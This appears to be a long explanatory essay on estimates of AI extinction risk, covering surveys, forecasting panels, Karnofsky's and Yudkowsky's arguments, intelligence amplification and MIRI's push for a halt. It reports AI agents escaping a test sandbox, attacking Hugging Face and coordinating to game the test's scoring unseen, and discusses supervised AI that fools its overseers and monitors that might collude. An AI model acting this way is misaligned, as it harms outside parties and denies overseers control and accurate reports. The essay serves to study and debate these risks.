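The yearly danger probably won't stay constant for fifty years, but the gain from intervening in year 40 instead of year 50 depends only on today's probability that AGI will arrive between those years. In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, TsviBT (2022) gave the general rule that the gain equals the number of years saved times the yearly probability of disaster around that time. He estimated this at a third to a half of a percentage point per year saved, or 3 to 5 points for ten years, which is close to his later figure for a 5% hazard.

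Assuming a constant hazard can make the gain look too small or too large. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years, but thinks that if it doesn't, the danger will then be 5% a year. Finishing ten years sooner gains 1.1 percentage points, even though she is more confident of early AGI than TsviBT thinks anyone should be. If she expects the later danger to be only 0.5% a year, perhaps because a world that lasts that long will have strict controls, the gain falls to 0.4 points. In March 2026, TsviBT himself called some of the 2022 model's background assumptions "rather questionable" in *New cause area*, where he made the case for amplification.

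The calculation also assumes that amplification would end the danger. If it has only a one in five chance of doing so, the 5.2 points become about 1 and the 1 point becomes 0.2. It is hard to say how clever people would need to be. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which TsviBT cites, sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Its reason is that surviving AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for the people alive now. In the August comments, TsviBT described a more modest target, an expected IQ of around 175, or about five standard deviations above average, for the children of parents who want it. He hopes that if enough parents choose this, some of the children will also happen to have the wisdom and creativity the problem needs.

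Very clever people might also build AGI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT (2025) says several people have raised this worry with him, and he devoted a second post to the ways amplification could increase the risk. The August *FAQ* deliberately leaves out these harms, so its figures don't account for them. One commenter claimed that people had already tried getting more brilliant minds to think about AGI, that this had mostly sped up AI, and that humanity lacked the right dispositions more than it lacked brains. TsviBT replied that humanity needs both, and that technology could at least supply the brains. He told another commenter that he hadn't thought the problem through enough to defend a position. The possibility of speeding up AGI matters more to a funder than the exact hazard rate, because it could turn the gain into a loss.

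Finally, the date has to come forward by ten years, and a single project might manage only one. If the annual risk is 5%, moving the rescue from year 50 to year 49 raises the chance that it comes in time by 0.4 percentage points. At 10%, the gain is 0.06 points. Money may speed up the laboratory work, but it can't make children grow up faster. One commenter thought that expectations about AGI made practically no difference to how much reprogenetics research gets done, because the law and social stigma were holding it back. TsviBT answered that dozens of people had given him early AGI as a reason for not working on it, and that attitudes to reproductive technology can change, as they did with IVF.

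### How it compares with other work

RobertM, who selected the *FAQ* for promotion on LessWrong, expects AGI sooner than TsviBT does but found the argument basically correct. He thought it should persuade even people who are fairly confident AGI is close, unless they believe work done today can still change what happens if AGI arrives very soon. TsviBT believes very little can be done in that case, unless alignment turns out to be easy.

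A small disagreement on this point is enough to reverse the conclusion. At 10% a year, AGI has a 41% chance of arriving within five years. A project that raised humanity's chance of surviving such an early arrival by 2.4 percentage points would add about 1 point overall, as much as bringing amplification forward by ten years. At 5% a year, an early arrival is less likely and amplification is worth more, so the project would have to raise that chance by about 23 points to match it. A researcher who leans towards the 10% figure and thinks her lie detector could be useful within five years may reasonably keep working on it.

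Other commenters asked whether the cleverer children would know enough in time. One pointed out that champion Go players need years of practice, and that alignment researchers might too. TsviBT agreed that education matters, but compared a brilliant physicist with one who is highly motivated and not very successful. Another reader, who supported the project, thought it would be more dignified to die having started it than without trying, even if it was bound to finish too late, but he considered playing to outs a more important reason than dignity. By Yudkowsky's definition, though, a project bound to finish too late would earn no dignity points.

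Another objection was moral, that unborn children can't consent to a treatment as adults can. TsviBT replied that parents already make many choices for their children, and that the field should collect the children's opinions as they grow up and use them to guide later parents. Several commenters compared the plan to eugenics, and one pointed to that movement's terrible record and to the decades it would take to discover side effects. TsviBT sees eugenics as subordinating the child to society, whereas he wants parents to choose freely for the child's own good. He admits that an authoritarian government could abuse the technology, for instance by making parents choose obedient children.

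TsviBT's case for amplification as an out is in tension with this answer, because it depends on valuing the children partly for what they might do about AI. He recognises the problem, and would mostly like society to leave AI risk out of its decision about reprogenetics and ask whether the technology is good for the children and whether people can handle it responsibly.

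## The view that the odds are not that low

Yudkowsky and Ladish both give advice to people who think humanity is losing badly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that it is. In *Success without dignity* (2023) he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups working on existential risk from AI hardly grow in size or influence and discover nothing very surprising. This estimate covers only takeover, and he thinks AI could go badly wrong in other ways.

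### Why luck might be enough

Karnofsky starts with AI that is about as capable as people. When he wrote, developers built their best systems mostly by training them to predict enormous amounts of text. They then used a little reinforcement learning, in which people judge what the system does and the training strengthens whatever they approve of. He thought such a system would probably, but not certainly, be dangerous by default. It might learn from the text what it means to do what its supervisor hopes it will do, and a little reinforcement might be enough to make that its aim. It might instead aim to earn as much reward as possible, including by fooling the supervisor. He thought the danger would be smaller if people checked each step of the work and not only the result, but he guessed that developers would move towards rewarding results.

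Developers could also take fairly obvious precautions. They could train some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could try hard to provoke bad behaviour and then train it away. They might even find a way to train a system on its own internal states, so that dishonesty becomes harder to learn. A researcher's lie detector would fit well among these precautions. Karnofsky admits that any of them could fail, but he says none seems to need a breakthrough.

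If alignment at this level turns out to be easy, companies will run far more aligned systems than misaligned ones. The aligned systems could do alignment research, look for threats and help enforce safety standards. Other copies would be making AI more capable at the same time. But Karnofsky doesn't think safety research has to keep pace with capabilities for long, because one easy and lasting alignment method might be enough, or one demonstration of danger so convincing that governments impose strict rules. AI might also become so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems.

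He thinks the pessimists should carry the burden of proof. A takeover is a fairly specific event, and knowing that humanity will make little effort is weak evidence about what else will happen, so being nearly certain of a takeover requires a strong argument. He adds that most successful human projects, including the eradication of smallpox, look messy up close. Flawed efforts may still work, just as a bed net full of holes may still protect someone from malaria.

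This point about the burden of proof is weaker than it looks, because lasting human control of far cleverer systems is also a specific outcome, so a pessimist can claim the same advantage. Yudkowsky also argues that experience with weaker systems won't carry over to the first one that can kill everyone. If he is right, success with human-level AI would be little evidence about its successors. Karnofsky replies that the human-level systems would do much of the work on those successors, and that even a few months might be enough time for a lot of it.

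Karnofsky considers three objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for anyone to use safe, human-level systems. Building AI that has no ambitious goals of its own might be very hard even at human level. A few misaligned systems might do irreparable damage even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He finds all three plausible but thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right.

A single correct objection could be enough to make the plan fail. If each of the three objections has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are wrong is 22%. At 49% each, it is 13%. Both results are above 10%, so his figures are consistent with one another, but someone could accept all of them and still expect humanity to lose.

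### What to work on if no miracle is needed

Karnofsky says that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time for the miracle and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. TsviBT's case for cleverer children is a thorough version of that view. Karnofsky thinks humanity could be doomed even if every project goes as well as anyone could reasonably expect, and could be fine even if nearly all of them go badly. Between those extremes, he thinks many things help a little, including alignment research, standards, monitoring and security. He adds that people who worry about AI would do well to communicate clearly, know the latest technology, make useful contacts and earn a good reputation with regulators and the public.

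This advice depends on Karnofsky's reason for being more hopeful, which is that ordinary improvements add up, rather than on the higher chance of survival itself. A higher chance is a good reason to work harder, because one more bit raises a 10% chance by much more than a 1% chance. But a project that adds more bits is the better project at either level. Suppose five modest efforts each add a fifth of a bit. If improvements add up, together they raise a 10% chance to 18%. Yudkowsky would say that they add almost nothing, because a single obstacle accounts for nearly all the danger and none of them removes it.

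The disagreement matters a good deal for how the researcher should judge her lie detector. If Karnofsky is right, a tool that catches three lies in ten is well worth having, because it makes training somewhat more accurate and other people's tools may catch some of the rest. If Yudkowsky is right, she should ask whether it would catch the one lie that matters when the system telling it is cleverer than she is.

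Karnofsky acknowledges that some of the work on his list, such as public relations, can be ugly. Some of the choices also have no clear answer, such as whether to take a job at an AI company when that may speed up AI. People inside the companies face the same question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

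Karnofsky suspects that the miracle view partly serves the interests of people who dislike this kind of work and would rather do, fund or look for revolutionary research. He says he doesn't normally like making such accusations. But he finds it strange to believe about almost any goal that only brilliant research matters, especially for people who think they have only a few years.

The pessimists can reasonably reply that a convenient belief can still be true, and that the accusation works in both directions. Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that researchers choose small, safe projects because those produce papers. MIRI has also since gone into politics, which people trying to avoid public relations would be unlikely to do. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, MIRI's Aaron Scher says that the field is trying to build AI far smarter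 than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". Karnofsky's suspicion fitted the MIRI of ten years ago better than it fits the present one.

### What AI researchers estimate

A researcher who gives humanity a 1% chance disagrees with most of her profession. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before the results came out.

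The main question, which had no deadline, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Scher told TVW that the median researcher gives about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone if people keep developing it. AI Impacts asked a slightly different question. It also covers futures in which people survive without any power, and it doesn't include the assumption that people keep developing AI.

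The researchers disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%. This means that at most about one researcher in twenty gave a figure above 70%, and 99% was a rare answer. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) notes that even Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher whose warnings alarmed many people in 2026, puts the chance of extinction at only about 50%.

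Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited didn't answer, and those who did may not be typical. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined because many took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. But the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few of their staff, some of whom are very worried.

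Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a smaller, more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. That is close to the AI Impacts result, though a sample of 103 is limited evidence.

A committed pessimist will object, with some justice, that most of these survey respondents have never studied the question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who began reading about extinction risk only recently, admits that his earlier arguments against it were the kind that first come to mind and already have well-known answers. Many respondents are probably in the position he was in then. But most of the people who have studied the question longest did so because it already worried them,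 so their average isn't neutral either.

### What forecasting panels estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asks experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range predictions, about AI. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a tournament on existential risks that it ran from June to October 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. The organisers gave participants incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

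The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers under two assumptions: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can by then match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

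| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Panel experts, mid-2026, assuming slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Panel experts, mid-2026, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

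The panel's question is broader than extinction in one way, because a catastrophe could kill a billion people and leave seven billion alive, but narrower in another, because a permanent loss of control without deaths wouldn't count. The answers depend far more on the threshold for a catastrophe than on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts, who counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The institute's experts gave their much larger catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress.

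Without assuming either slow or rapid progress, the institute's experts put the chance of the catastrophe they were forecasting at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and if medians could be combined like one person's probabilities, the 2% would imply about a one in four chance of rapid progress. The 5% forecast, which assumes rapid progress, is therefore the relevant one for someone who is sure progress will be rapid.

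It is hard to tell how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that an earlier question asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. The institute agreed to correct another fault the reader had found in its description of the results.

### Whether these forecasts deserve much trust

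The panel may be expecting AI to progress too slowly. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The measure tracks the longest software tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a system that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then AI had made most of the progress expected by December, with more than seven months to go. The researchers AI Impacts surveys have also kept moving their dates earlier. In 2016 they thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and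 by the end of 2024 their date was 2042.

Pessimists can fairly use this against the panel's 2%, since experts who expect slow progress will also expect less danger. But in the panel's own answers, going from slow to rapid progress raises the median for 2050 from 1% to 5%, which is still very far from 99%. To reach 99%, a pessimist has to think that the experts also misjudge how dangerous rapid progress would be. They may well misjudge it, but a low forecast for the length of software tasks wouldn't show that they do, or in which direction.

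Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has published an open letter to a prominent critic who doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much cleverer. Alexander shows that newer systems soon did what the critic doubted they would. Although the critic was wrong about what AI could do, he might still be right that people can keep capable AI under control.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends defining the event exactly, setting a deadline and waiting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the event is everyone's death. Survival still provides some evidence. If one person gives a 90% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 10%, and everyone is still alive after ten years, the result favours the second forecast by nine to one. But MIRI's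 most extreme claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so it can't be tested before then.

Harford suggests watching smaller disasters, which may provide evidence about larger ones. Tetlock is part of a project at the institute in which AI systems forecast losses of many sizes. These systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this success fades on less ordinary ones. Questions about an unprecedented catastrophe are about as far from ordinary as questions can be, and human superforecasters have the same difficulty with them.

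It would be a mistake to count the AI systems' answers as additional evidence. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers vary far less than those of human researchers. But nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the published results were probably in their training data. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

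### Multiplying many steps

Surveys can show that a 1% estimate is unusual, but to judge whether it is wrong, one has to look at how people arrive at it. They often list everything that has to go right and multiply the chances. If survival needs ten things to go right, and each has a 60% chance, the product is about 0.6%.

Multiplying the average chances of ten necessary steps can give an estimate that is much too low. It works only if the steps are independent, and they may share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is basically easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each has 25%. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, roughly fifty times the 0.6% that multiplying the averages gives. The ten steps may also be only one way of surviving. If there were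 twenty independent ways, each with a 0.6% chance, humanity's chance would be about 11%.

The product can also be too high. People are reluctant to give low chances to steps that sound reasonable, and the error grows with every step. Somebody who gives 60% to each of three steps when the right figure is 30% gets 21.6% instead of 2.7%. She may also overlook some steps. And one step can make another less likely. A company might need both a long lead over its competitors and complete openness about its safety methods. If each has a 50% chance but the two can never happen together, multiplication gives 25%, but the right answer is zero.

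Optimists also multiply probabilities, but for the steps that lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could ruin civilisation or kill billions of people without causing extinction, so an argument for extinction also has to explain how AI would kill the survivors. This extra step lowers the estimated probability of extinction. But according to the paper, extinction could also happen without civilisation collapsing first, so anyone who treats collapse as a necessary step and multiplies by its probability will underestimate the risk.

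Very low estimates are especially sensitive to what they leave out. If a pessimist has overlooked a route to survival with an independent 5% chance of working, adding it would raise an estimate of 1% to about 6%, but an estimate of 30% only to 33.5%. Even people who have thought about the problem for decades can easily overlook a route, as Yudkowsky's change of mind about a legal ban suggests. The same argument applies to anyone who is 99.9% sure that AI is safe, since one overlooked danger can multiply their estimate of the risk many times.

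None of this establishes the right number. A researcher who arrives at 1% by multiplying probabilities should probably raise her estimate somewhat, though she has less reason to if she arrives at it because she thinks a single problem is nearly unsolvable. In either case she would do well to give some weight to Karnofsky's model, because it is much harder to be 99% sure of an argument about technology that hasn't been built than to find the argument convincing.

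### The July break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's account of their findings, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could game it. OpenAI's researchers didn't know the attack was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

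This is bad news for Karnofsky's first step. He had hoped that AI would learn to do what its supervisors want, and feared that it would learn to earn a high score by whatever means worked. The agents' behaviour looks a lot like what he feared. It also makes his point about numbers less comforting, because aligned systems can outnumber misaligned ones only if the systems don't all share the same fault, and well over half the agents joined in. An AI monitor trained the same way as the systems it watches might have joined them.

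The break-in was still a long way from a takeover. The agents seem to have been trying to get a better result on a test rather than to gain power, and investigators were able to reconstruct what they did. The response was also better than the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2022, in which managers explain a warning away and carry on. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Irving thinks this is too little, because the companies could stop without waiting for one another. But Karnofsky had said that a convincing demonstration of danger might be enough to change the course of events, and some of the institute's forecasters expected the same, which was one reason they gave for why a catastrophe might stop short of killing 10% of humanity. The break-in is the first fair test of that hope, and the result depends on whether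 governments and companies do more than agree.

Paul Christiano, whose ideas Karnofsky drew on heavily, has become more alarmed. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This doesn't contradict Karnofsky, who never said the risk was small.

Karnofsky also hoped that AI would do much of the safety research, and AI has become more useful for research since he wrote. *Will AI kill us all* describes systems that can propose and test improvements to themselves, including changes that make them better at finding further improvements, though it warns that this doesn't yet amount to a self-sustaining acceleration. Such skills would speed up dangerous work as well as safety work. Their results are easiest to trust when somebody can check them, as with a mathematical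 proof or a forecast that comes due next month. Nobody can yet do this for a method of aligning a system that doesn't exist. If AIs doing research behave as the July agents did, they will look for whatever makes their results score well, and their human colleagues may not find out until they rely on those results. This gives the researcher with the lie detector a reason to carry on, whether she puts humanity's chance at 1% or 50%, provided she tests her tool on agents that are trying to beat it.

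## Stopping AI development instead of solving alignment

A researcher who gives alignment a 1% chance of being solved in time can try to raise that chance, or she can try to delay superintelligence, which can't kill anyone until it is built. MIRI spent most of its history on alignment, but since 2023 it has taken the second approach and now works mainly towards an international halt to AI development.

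### How MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this belief was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI concentrated on alignment. It later spent some years building a community of people interested in the problem. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner forms beliefs and makes decisions, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had mostly failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

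MIRI began to cut back its alignment research around then and moved into communication and governance in 2023. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the move in a strategy update in January 2024. MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. Politicians and the public were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. When Bourgon went to a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

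Bourgon therefore expected to rank policy and communication above research. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. This is a consistent reason to switch plans, because a researcher choosing between two plans only needs to know which is better.

One MIRI staff member dissented in the same update. The dissenter expected research to remain MIRI's real strength, doubted that large regulatory successes would come within one to three years, and thought technical work on safety standards for regulators and AI companies was more promising. A reader of the update predicted that MIRI would fail in politics and also put people off technical research. That is a real danger, because a halt is of little use if nobody has worked on what comes after it.

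The new strategy started slowly. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, when it was mostly hiring and training people. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million and held its first fundraiser in six years. It wanted to raise $6 million to bring its reserves back up to two years' spending, but didn't know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund the new strategy.

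MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team. The communications team had about seven people and had put most of its effort into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of its members, Yudkowsky and Soares. The book came out that September and reached seventh place on the New York Times non-fiction list. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI conceded that this had not yet led to much action.

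A sceptical donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell. An employee replied that MIRI tries many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, and doesn't justify each one in detail. The employee considered the book a clear success and the last big research push a good bet that had produced essentially nothing. The answer is honest, but it gives a donor little help in estimating how much each million dollars raises the chance of a halt.

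In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held up the book in Congress in January. They also wrote that AI agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and had soon reached the internet, but that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. If companies take two months to disclose such an incident, governments can't rely on their reports to enforce a halt.

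### What research a halt needs

MIRI wants much more than a short pause. In his 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. One compromise would be for countries to ban everyone else's work and run a single, carefully controlled project together. MIRI rejected this in September 2025 and thought that by far the most likely result would be everyone's death. The project's scientists would have no competitors, but they would still have to align a superintelligence on the first try.

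If governments want a halt, they will need a way to check that others are complying. Soares proposes tracking advanced chips, since training a leading system takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. According to Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he wants the United States and China to treat these chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with inspectors who know where they are and monitor them. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone.

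MIRI's governance researchers have drafted an international agreement along these lines. They are also studying what governments could do today with different levels of political will, how to verify what a chip is doing without its owner being able to tamper with the result, and what legislation would require this. Because better methods can let a developer build the same system with fewer chips, the draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research is much harder to police than a large data centre, which uses as much electricity as a town, because a better training method may fit in a notebook. The researchers think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that further progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

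If governments won't agree to halt AI development, MIRI would settle for an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment governments would need to shut down a dangerous project later. An off switch requires much of the same research as a halt, and governments could build one without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A funder who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving AI could reasonably pay for it too.

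Security also matters, because a company that can't keep its work secret will find it hard to stop development once it has something worth stealing. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back, somebody would probably steal the system or the techniques behind it.

The researcher with the lie detector could keep working on her tool and still help bring about a halt. An outside inspector might use it on a company's newest system and find evidence that persuades a government to act. The tool would have to work only on today's AI, which is much easier than keeping a superintelligence honest. Pursuing a halt mostly means setting aside work that would help only if somebody built superintelligence soon, though MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research.

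### Whether a halt is any likelier than alignment

An international halt might be just as improbable as an alignment breakthrough. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk, and have since interviewed arms-control negotiators. In October 2026 they told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty with China has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. They also said that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

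The Harrises do expect a deal eventually, made directly between the two presidents after an AI incident has killed people. Their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Researchers have a good reason to prepare now, since leaders who want an agreement quickly will need a text and a way to check compliance. But relying on such an incident is grim, and it would have to frighten both governments while leaving them able to respond.

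For a halt to AI development to save humanity, governments must agree to it, it must last long enough, and somebody must use the time well. Let *a*, *h* and *u* be the chances of these steps, each assuming that the previous step succeeded, and let *s* be humanity's chance of survival without a lasting halt. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then *ahu* + (1 − *ah*)*s*. The table uses illustrative values of 50% for *h*, 40% for *u* and 1% for *s*.

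| Chance that governments agree | Humanity's chance of survival | Gain from adding one point to *u* | Gain from adding one point to *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.01 points | 0.99 points |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.05 points | 0.95 points |
| 50% | 10.8% | 0.25 points | 0.75 points |

With a 10% chance of an agreement, humanity's chance of survival is about three times what it would be with no chance of one, although a halt is still unlikely. What an individual researcher should do also depends on how much she can change each probability. In that row, each extra percentage point on the chance of agreement adds about 0.2 points to humanity's chance of survival, while an extra point on *s* adds 0.95. She should work on the agreement only if she can raise its chance at least about five times as much as she could raise *s* with the same effort. Somebody who thinks a single, nearly unsolvable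 problem stands in the way of alignment may well believe she can. Karnofsky has less reason to believe this, because he thinks many modest efforts help.

The routes also support each other. Alignment research and human intelligence amplification can both raise *u* as well as *s*. Alignment research can raise *u* because a halt gives it time to succeed. Preparing to use that time becomes more valuable as a halt becomes more likely.

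The figure for *h* depends on how long the work would take. If a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. At 1% a year, the chance is 82%. Governments can learn from a failed inspection and tighten the rules, whereas Yudkowsky expects no second try at aligning a superintelligence. But they have to maintain the halt every year. The formula also assumes that a collapsed halt leaves humanity no worse off, which would be false if careful developers had stopped while careless ones continued in secret.

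Some people fear that a pause would stop AI progress for much longer than intended. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends heavily on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period with little money and little progress. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

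How much the risk of permanent stagnation counts against a pause depends on the odds. Suppose a pause has a 90% chance of ending in permanent stagnation and a 10% chance of leading to a safe superintelligence later. Even someone who cares only about getting a safe superintelligence should prefer the pause if they think going ahead has a 1% chance of success, but should prefer going ahead if they think it has a 90% chance. So this is a good objection to a pause from someone who thinks the risk of going ahead is moderate, but a weak one if MIRI's estimate is right.

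### What happened in 2026

Public support for slowing down grew quickly in the autumn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), Coxon's resignation post of 8 September had more than 150 million views within days, and its readers included legislators who had largely avoided regulating AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists the letter alongside a New York Times article by columnist Ezra Klein, who called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

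Many of these people don't share MIRI's estimate. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares observes that AI researchers now widely accept a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. A person can support a halt on that basis, and a campaign that required everyone to accept 99% would be much smaller. Companies also still need employees to build the systems, so a large enough group of them could slow development by refusing to take part.

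Amodei's September essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and slowing development in both the United States and China, though he admitted that including China would be difficult. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, and Trump immediately rejected the idea because the country might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. GZERO Media also thinks the executives have a financial motive, since their companies are preparing to sell shares to the public and are short of money and data centres, so a slower race would suit them. That motive makes their support weaker evidence that they are alarmed, but it also makes their companies more likely to slow down.

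OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The companies gave something up by pausing, and they showed that stopping is possible. But both were mainly reacting to trouble with their own systems, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

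The US government went less far. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, has no legal force, and covers how companies supervise themselves rather than how fast they build. In October, Google and Meta released new models that they presented as among the most advanced (Zvi, *AI #190*).

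Soares sees some hope in the government's limits on exporting Anthropic's models, in Xi Jinping's remarks about not losing control of the technology, and in Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. He also points out that international agreements often come quickly in a crisis.

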